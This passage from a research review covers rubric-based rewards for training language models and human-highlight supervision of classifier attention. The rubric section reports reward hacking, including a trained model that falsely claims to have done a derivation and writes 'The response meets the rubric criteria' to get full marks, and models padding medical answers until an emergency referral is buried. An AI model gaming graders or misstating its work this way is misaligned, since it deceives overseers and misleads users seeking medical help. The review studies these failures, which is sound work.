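The reversal was also much weaker on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria and 22.5% of the weight is for things to avoid. Among prompts where judging with and without the rubric both produced a winner, the panel preferred the trained model on 68% with the rubric and the original model on 57% without it. The better balance between things to do and things to avoid may explain the weaker reversal, but the two sets of rubrics also differ in other ways.

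### The same criteria, combined differently

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, attributes more of the problem to adding the criteria into one score. Its experiments trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on RubricHub's medical prompts, using criteria written by models, with Doubao-mini judging whether answers met them. A different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then scored the results on two sets of HealthBench criteria, both written by physicians. "Coverage" is the score on the criteria specific to each question. "Appropriateness" is the score on broader criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

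Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model gave a 10,900-character reply that failed both of the physicians' broader criteria, including one against burying the referral in text.

The researchers had found the incentive for this before any training. They edited the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the summed reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, less than the 1.1-point change from a harmless paraphrase.

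The proposed method, ProRubric, keeps the criteria but changes how the marks are combined. A language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups, rewrites each group as a paragraph, and adds a failure clause naming a fault that cancels the group's credit. A group earns credit only if all its criteria are met. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
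|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical weights tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, length limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score from 1 to 10 | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

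Grouping helps because the value of meeting one criterion then depends on the others in its group. Suppose the fever rubric groups the critical criterion with two minor ones, for a total weight of 7 out of 10. If the model meets each minor criterion 90% of the time and the critical one 10% of the time, independently, then raising the critical one's rate by 10 percentage points adds 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.057, to the average reward. The same increase for a minor one adds only 0.0063. Improving the critical criterion therefore adds nine times as much reward as improving a minor one, compared with five times when the criteria are summed.

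Changing only how marks are combined recovered some of the lost appropriateness. Grouping the criteria in their original wording recovered about a third, and using one overall score recovered nearly 40%. But the single-group version, which adds no marks together, still ended 17 points below the original model. Most of the damage must therefore have another cause, and gaps in the criteria are a likely one.

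Fine-tuning on example answers did much better, scoring 66.3 on appropriateness with about the same coverage as ProRubric. The answers came with RubricHub, which kept the best of six attempts by rubric score. Rubrics may therefore be safer for choosing examples than as a reward to maximise, although part of the benefit may come from the good examples themselves. Fine-tuning also lowered the model's score on a medical exam by 5.7 points.

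Training on the summed score lowered appropriateness by 11 points in science and 7 in dialogue but raised it by 16 in writing, as marked by a model on a different set of criteria. When two models compared answers without a rubric, both chose the original model's answers more often in medicine. In science, one chose the original model's answer in 1% of the pairs it could decide and the other in 90%, so it is unclear whether the science answers got worse.

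### Penalties for needless content

An ordinary deduction has the same weakness as the sum, because a model can offset the deduction by adding more content. A failure clause prevents this within its group. Before training, adding a needless medical test to an answer raised the summed reward by 0.3 points but lowered ProRubric's reward by 5.8. But after training, removing the failure clauses lowered appropriateness by only 2.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs.

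A penalty can also cover faults that no criterion names. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, call the usual rubric score recall, since it measures how much of the wanted content an answer includes. They add precision, the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, and combine the two:

reward = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. At β = 1, an answer with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.3 scores 0.45, while one with a recall and precision of 0.7 scores 0.7. The sum would have ranked the first answer higher.

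Versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model were trained on RubricHub's model-written criteria, with another Qwen model as the grader. GPT-5.4 then compared their answers with the original model's. The version trained on recall alone won 10.6% of comparisons on medical prompts from RubricHub and 22.1% on HealthBench. The version trained on both recall and precision won 68.0% and 74.1%, with similar coverage and much shorter answers.

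This is the largest improvement among these remedies, although it is again measured by a model's preferences. The method also depends on the rubric in a new way, because it counts a sentence as necessary only if the sentence helps to meet a criterion. Useful advice that the rubric's author forgot now lowers the score. The developer's choice of β also sets an exchange rate between missing content and needless content.

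### Leaving out criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout* (August 2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues tried making the rubric harder to exploit by ignoring a random share of a prompt's criteria at each training step. Within a step, they scored all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria. A model that has learned to open every answer with a summary, for example, then gets credit for it only some of the time.

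They trained Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on RubricHub's model-written criteria, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. A stricter grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then scored the trained models on a hard subset of HealthBench and on ResearchQA, a science benchmark. HealthBench's criteria come from physicians, and ResearchQA's are drawn from survey articles. The table shows Sonnet's scores for the largest model, at their peak and averaged over steps 400 to 600.

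| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but hardly changed the peak. Dropping similar criteria together worked better, because otherwise a near-copy of a dropped criterion keeps rewarding the same trick. A method that gave more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most ended at 27.0 in medicine, below the ordinary sum. Each condition had only one run, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

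Stopping at the peak would have worked better than any of this. In science, the ordinary run's peak of 67.5 is 10 points above the best late score with dropout. But the peak is hard to recognise without paying for a strict grader. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no grader. The model writes answers with the rubric provided, and they measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers drops when the rubric is removed. In all four of their main runs, this drop was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

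Dropout also leaves the relative weights of the criteria unchanged. If three of the six fever criteria are dropped at random, the critical one is kept half the time. In those cases answer B beats answer A by 5 points to 2, and in the rest A wins by 3 to 0. Each answer wins half the time, so on average training still doesn't favour B, the answer that mentions the doctor.

### When every answer gets full marks

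GRPO trains on each answer's advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If all eight answers to a prompt get the same score, whether 1 or 0.6, every advantage is zero and the rubric provides no training signal for that prompt.

Any other term in the reward can then determine the advantages. Suppose one of the eight tied answers loses 0.01 for being too long. Dividing by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others 0.38. These are almost exactly the advantages they would have had if the long answer had scored 0 and the rest 1, so a trivial penalty has almost the same effect as a complete failure.

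In October 2026, Wang and colleagues reported how common such ties can become. They first trained a model on example answers from a larger model that could see the rubric, then used reinforcement learning on RubricHub's science prompts. Models had written the criteria, and Qwen3-32B marked the answers. After 600 steps, all eight of the model's answers got full marks on 41.2% of prompts.

The model sometimes scored well by claiming to meet the criteria without doing so. When asked to derive a formula from statistical physics, it wrote that it had presented the derivation, added "The response meets the rubric criteria", and scored 1.0, the most a real derivation could have scored. A keyword search flagged three quarters of its answers for claims of this kind. When the same grader re-marked the flagged answers with instructions to require the actual content, the average score over all answers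 fell from 0.83 to 0.40.

A second model had first learned by matching the larger model's word probabilities on the second model's own answers, instead of copying finished answers. The search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and its score fell slightly, from 0.894 to 0.889.

Answers can tie because they really are alike, so a tie may not be a failure of the rubric or the grader. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, trained a model to write both answers and rubrics, and also used a model to give the scores. On 100 test prompts, the share with tied scores stayed between 27% and 32% up to step 800 and reached 44% at step 1,000. Their method checks how much the tied answers differ in wording and meaning. It skips the prompt if the answers are nearly identical. If they vary, it uses the prompt to train the model to write a rubric that better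 separates them.

*RuACT* (2026) instead splits a criterion that every answer meets into finer ones. A model proposes the new criteria, and the method keeps at most three that some of the current answers pass and others fail. In the fever rubric, "advises fluids" might become "says how much to give" and "lists signs of dehydration". The new criteria share the old one's weight, so fluids don't count for more than before. But a criterion can separate the answers without being useful to a parent, so the model being trained may learn to add details that make no difference to the baby.

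## What happens when highlighted words become attention targets

Unlike rubrics, which give each criterion a weight, highlights show only which words led a person to a label, so the training formula has to supply the weights.

Most of this work concerns classifiers that sort text into categories, such as hateful and harmless posts. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) introduced a dataset that many later studies use. Three workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site labelled each of about 20,000 posts as hateful, offensive or normal. If most of them chose hateful or offensive, two or three workers highlighted the words that could justify that label. They highlighted about 5.5 words per post, and the average post has 23. The workers who highlighted a post weren't always those who had labelled it, so some were explaining someone else's label.

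Highlights are meant to help the classifier make correct decisions for the reasons people give. A classifier trained only on labels may learn that posts mentioning Muslims or gay people tend to be hateful, and then flag harmless posts that mention them. Highlights could direct it to the insult instead, but they don't always. "Moslems" is among the three most common content words in the highlights of hateful posts, so a model that copied the highlights would still attend to the group's name.

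### What attention and attribution measure

Most of these studies use BERT, a language model from 2018. Its standard version has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, each with its own attention weights. Researchers usually take the weights at a summary position at the start of the text, which the classifier uses to predict the label. A high weight there means that one head drew heavily on a word, but the word may not have affected the label, because the other 143 heads may have carried different information.

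Attribution scores estimate how much each word contributed to the final label. LIME, for example, deletes words and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the classifier's output. Other methods use gradients or trace each word's contribution through all the layers. The different methods often give conflicting scores for the same sentence.

To train on highlights, developers add a second loss:

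total loss = classification loss + λ × highlight loss

The highlight loss measures how far the attention weights or attribution scores are from the mask, and λ sets how much that counts.

### Five highlighted words share one unit of attention

Suppose a post has 20 words and an annotator highlights five. The mask contains five 1s, but attention weights add up to 1, so they can't match it. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, nevertheless use the raw mask as the target, with squared error. Summed over the words, their loss is

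Σ(a − r)²

where a is the attention on a word and r is its entry in the mask, 1 or 0. The best fit puts 0.2 on each highlighted word and 0 elsewhere, which leaves a loss of 5 × 0.8², or 3.2.

*X-MuTeST* (Rehman, Kasu and colleagues, 2026) also uses the raw mask, but with cross-entropy, −Σ r log a. Its attention weights also add up to 1, so the best fit is the same. *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Stacey, Belinkov and Rei, 2021) first divides the mask by its sum. Each highlighted word then has a target of 0.2, and the squared error can reach zero.

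The three losses have the same best fit, but they judge other patterns differently.

| Attention on the 20 words | Squared error, targets of 1 | Squared error, targets of 0.2 | Cross-entropy, targets of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 on each highlighted word | 3.20 | 0 | 8.05 |
| 0.6 on one highlighted word, 0.1 on the other four | 3.40 | 0.20 | 9.72 |
| 0.05 on every word in the post | 4.55 | 0.15 | 14.98 |

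In the middle column, spreading attention evenly over the whole post gets a lower loss than putting it all on the highlighted words but favouring one of them. An annotator who thought one slur mattered most would surely disagree with that ranking. All three losses treat the five highlighted words as equally important and the other 15 as worthless, though the annotator expressed neither view.

Mathew and colleagues' conversion is gentler. They average the annotators' masks and apply a softmax, which exponentiates each value and divides by the total. If everyone highlighted the same five words, each gets a target of 0.095 and each unmarked word gets 0.035, a ratio of 2.7. A temperature setting can sharpen the contrast. At 0.2, the targets are 0.196 and 0.001, a ratio of 148 before rounding. Mathew and colleagues choose the temperature by testing on validation data, so the ratio doesn't come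 from the annotators. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026) describes the same conversion.

For normal posts, which nobody highlighted, this method sets a target of equal attention on every word. Eilertsen and colleagues instead switch off the highlight loss for those posts, so they have no attention target.

### What an unmarked word can mean

The mask records every word the annotator didn't highlight as 0, but annotators leave words out for different reasons. In "You are a complete idiot and a liar", the word "and" is irrelevant. "You" provides context, because "I am a complete idiot" wouldn't be abuse. An annotator might highlight "idiot" and leave out "liar" as redundant, since one insult is enough to justify the label. In a longer post, the annotator might stop after the first few insults.

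Instructions can create such gaps too. In the e-SNLI dataset, annotators explain whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) say in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* that the instructions led annotators not to highlight words that appear in both sentences. Given "The man is asleep" and "The man is awake", they would highlight "asleep" and "awake" but not "man", although the sentences contradict each other only if they are about the same man. Training on these highlights made the classifier less accurate, which Nguyen and colleagues blame on the instructions.

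In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) measured how missing highlighted words affect a model's accuracy. They used MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset in which annotators had highlighted the sentences needed to answer each question. BERT's accuracy was 68% on the whole text and 74% on the highlighted parts alone. That advantage vanished once they had removed about 40% of the highlighted words at random. Adding the same number of unhighlighted words reduced accuracy much less. A loss that penalizes missed and extra words equally therefore doesn't match their effects on accuracy.

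Annotators also disagree about which words to highlight. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for the HateXplain highlights, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Rehman and colleagues had three people highlight posts in each of three languages, then redo the work with more guidance, which raised agreement from 61–80% to 81–85%. This made the target more consistent, but it may also have taught annotators to suppress honest differences.

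There is no obvious way to merge conflicting masks. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) reports that training on every word that anyone had highlighted mostly worked better than training only on words that everyone had highlighted, so the disputed words probably carried useful information. But when Muscato and colleagues tested Eilertsen and colleagues' method on HateXplain, accuracy was 67.4% with every highlighted word, 69.6% with a majority vote, and 68.4% with soft masks and soft labels. On a Portuguese dataset, the figures were 89.7%, 90.4% and 90.9%, respectively. Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer targets generally do better, but these results are mixed and come from only one random seed.

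### Attention that looks right

Eilertsen and colleagues' experiment shows most clearly what the highlight loss changes. They trained a single head of BERT on the HateXplain masks and varied the strength of the loss. A post counts as a match in the overlap score if its high-attention words and highlighted words overlap by more than half.

| Strength of highlight loss | Overlap with human highlights | Classification F1 |
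|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.019 | 0.671 |
| 0.5 | 0.477 | 0.669 |
| 10 | 0.537 | 0.683 |
| 100 | 0.572 | 0.694 |

The model's attention went from almost never matching the highlights to matching them in over half of cases. Classification F1, which balances missed posts against false alarms, rose unevenly, by at most 2.3 points. Its standard deviation between runs was 0.010 at a strength of 10.

Removing the words with the most attention lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.417, compared with 0.447 for an ordinary BERT and 0.424 for the BERT that Mathew and colleagues had trained on highlights. The drop should have been larger than the others if the highlighted words had become the classifier's real reasons. However, the classifier kept its confidence better than either of those models when it saw only the high-attention words. There is therefore strong evidence that its attention looks more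 human, but mixed evidence that its attention explains its decisions more accurately.

The original hope was that highlights would reduce bias. Here too, how closely a classifier's attention resembles human highlights is evidently a poor guide to whether the classifier behaves better. One measure of bias is how well a classifier separates toxic from normal posts that mention the same group. In Mathew and colleagues' BERT, training on highlights raised this score from 0.762 to 0.807, although the model's attention came to resemble the highlights slightly less. In Eilertsen and colleagues' experiment, the resemblance rose sharply, but the score stayed between 0.711 and 0.722 at every strength.

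### Does the classifier rely on the highlighted words?

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained a model related to BERT to tell positive from negative film reviews, using masks derived from people's ratings of individual phrases. During training, they pushed the top layer's attention weights towards the masks, after dividing each mask by its number of marked words. They then checked whether attributions from other methods, which the training hadn't targeted, had also moved closer to the masks.

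The table's two match columns give the chance that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, so 50% is no better than guessing. DecompX traces each word's contribution through the whole network. In the "strict" versions, the experimenters forced the highlight loss close to its lowest possible value. The last two columns show classification F1 on the original kind of review and on Movies, a dataset of longer reviews that the model hadn't trained on.

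| Training | Match, top-layer attention | Match, DecompX | F1, original | F1, Movies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6% | 58.5% | 94.4 | 91.0 |
| Top layer guided | 78.6% | 58.4% | 94.3 | 93.1 |
| Top layer guided, strict | 87.6% | 57.6% | 94.5 | 90.6 |
| All layers guided, strict | 63.2% | 76.9% | 91.1 | 89.6 |

Guiding the top layer made its attention look far more human, but tracing with DecompX showed no change in what the classifier relied on. The model probably kept using other words in its lower layers, which the highlight loss didn't measure. Ferreira and colleagues call this hacking the loss, and it closely resembles reward hacking. One other tracing method showed a small shift, from 59.0% to 64.5%.

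Only strict guidance across all layers clearly made the classifier rely more on the marked words, and it also lowered F1 on every dataset in the study. The milder guidance helped somewhat on unfamiliar reviews, mostly because fewer of the 15 training runs turned out badly. Greater reliance on the marked words doesn't seem to have caused this gain in robustness.

This study covers one model and one task, and Rehman and colleagues' results are more encouraging. They trained two multilingual models on Hindi, Telugu and English posts, with and without highlights. When tested with LIME, which wasn't part of the training, the models trained with highlights matched the human highlights more closely in all six comparisons. The gain in F1 for individual words ranged from 0.004 to 0.078 and was negligible in Hindi. Accuracy also rose in all six, by 0.5 to 5.3 percentage points. Rehman and colleagues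 report a single figure for each setting, with no margin of error, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would recur.

They also compute attention weights differently from the other studies, by comparing each word's final representation with that of the summary position. Training on the mask therefore directly changes the representation that predicts the label. That could make it harder to reduce the loss without changing the classifier's behaviour, though they didn't test this.

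### Gains in accuracy and robustness

The best early evidence that highlights can improve accuracy comes from Stacey and colleagues' work on e-SNLI. They trained BERT with 25 random seeds. Supervising three attention heads raised accuracy on the standard test from 89.8% to 90.2%. It also raised accuracy on most of the harder or unfamiliar tests, including by 0.8 points on a difficult subset and by 0.8 and 0.9 points on two sets of sentences from other sources. With DeBERTa, a stronger model, the gain on the standard test was only 0.1 points.

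In a control experiment, shuffling each mask so that it marked the wrong words reduced accuracy to 89.5%, below that of ordinary training. The benefit therefore came from the words people chose, not merely from adding a second loss.

The improvement may not have come from the exact weights, though. In the last layer of ordinary BERT, only 23% of the summary position's attention went to the first sentence of each pair. Supervising all 12 heads in that layer raised this to 51%. Models often predict the answer on this task from the second sentence alone, so a rough shift in attention toward the first could explain much of the improvement.

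Improvement is far less dependable across a wider range of tasks. Kamp and colleagues trained four models on 14 tasks, three times each, with a loss that treats the attention on each word as a separate yes-or-no prediction. Average performance improved in 27 of the 56 model-task pairs, about what chance would produce. By their own test of consistency, only about 10 of the 56 pairs improved reliably, and half of those used BERT.

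The most striking success was in recognising arguments. Highlights raised BERT's F1 by 14% on topics it hadn't trained on and by 1% on familiar ones. This is consistent with highlights teaching the general form of an argument rather than the vocabulary of a particular debate. But of the other three models, two didn't benefit on either kind of topic, and the third had only a small, unreliable gain on familiar topics.

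Kamp and colleagues also measured how much the unmarked words matter. For each text, they took the classifier's confidence in the right label when it saw the full text and subtracted its confidence when it saw only the highlighted words. The classifier was often right on texts where this difference was large, meaning that the unmarked words helped most. This is partly arithmetic, because a difference of 0.9 requires a confidence of at least 0.9 on the full text, and at that confidence the classifier must be right.

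### Asking less of the mask

A developer can drop the requirement that highlighted words share one unit of attention. Nguyen and colleagues, working with an older type of network, found that training the attention weights directly on the mask didn't work. Instead, they took the raw scores that the network uses to compute attention and passed each one separately through the logistic function. Five words can then all score close to 1. Raw scores of 5 and 9 become 0.993 and 0.9999, which both fit the mask, but the second word gets about 55 times as much attention. The annotator didn't say which highlighted words matter more, and training no longer treats that as a requirement to give them equal attention. However, the loss still pushes the logistic values of unmarked words towards zero.

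Carton and colleagues addressed the unmarked words. Their model first predicts which words matter and then predicts the answer. They made three main changes:

- A missed highlight costs more than an extra one, up to five times as much.
- The second stage can still see words that the first stage considers unimportant, with a tag attached.
- The model selects whole sentences where the annotators had done so.

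On MultiRC, the best version reached 71.2%, compared with 68.1% for plain BERT and 67.0% for a model that treated all errors alike and hid the unselected words. The gain over plain BERT was 1.3 points on a fact-checking dataset and 0.4 on e-SNLI, where it wasn't statistically significant. These results come from the best of 72 versions (36 for e-SNLI), so they probably overstate the method's benefit. But in a separate analysis of all the versions, penalising missed words more heavily helped on the first two datasets.

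Training only on the examples with useful highlights didn't help. Carton and colleagues ignored an example's highlights whenever the model couldn't get the right answer from the highlighted words alone. This made no clear difference on MultiRC and lowered accuracy on the other two datasets, possibly because it left less data to learn from. Supervising only some attention heads worked better. Stacey and colleagues got their best results by supervising three of the twelve heads in the last layer, which left the other nine available for other functions.

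Another option is to train the model to predict the mask as a separate task. In 2022, Kim, Lee and Sohn hid parts of each mask, trained BERT to fill them in, and then trained it to classify posts. In Eilertsen and colleagues' comparison on HateXplain, this method had the best classification F1, at 0.699, and the best scores on all three measures of bias. Its attention overlapped with the highlights only slightly more than ordinary BERT's did (0.141 against 0.130), so the model could learn from the highlights without its attention closely matching them.

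*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) separates the two tasks completely. A small network takes the attention weights of a finished BERT classifier and gives each word a separate probability that a person would highlight it. The classifier doesn't change, so its accuracy can't fall. On tasks that the small network hadn't trained on, its F1 for individual words was between 0.40 and 0.47, while the best existing attribution method scored between 0.35 and 0.40. The small network had an advantage because only it had learned from highlights.

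A forum moderator could use such a network to find the offensive part of a long post quickly. But someone appealing a ban needs to know why the classifier flagged the post, and the network predicts only which words a person would have highlighted.
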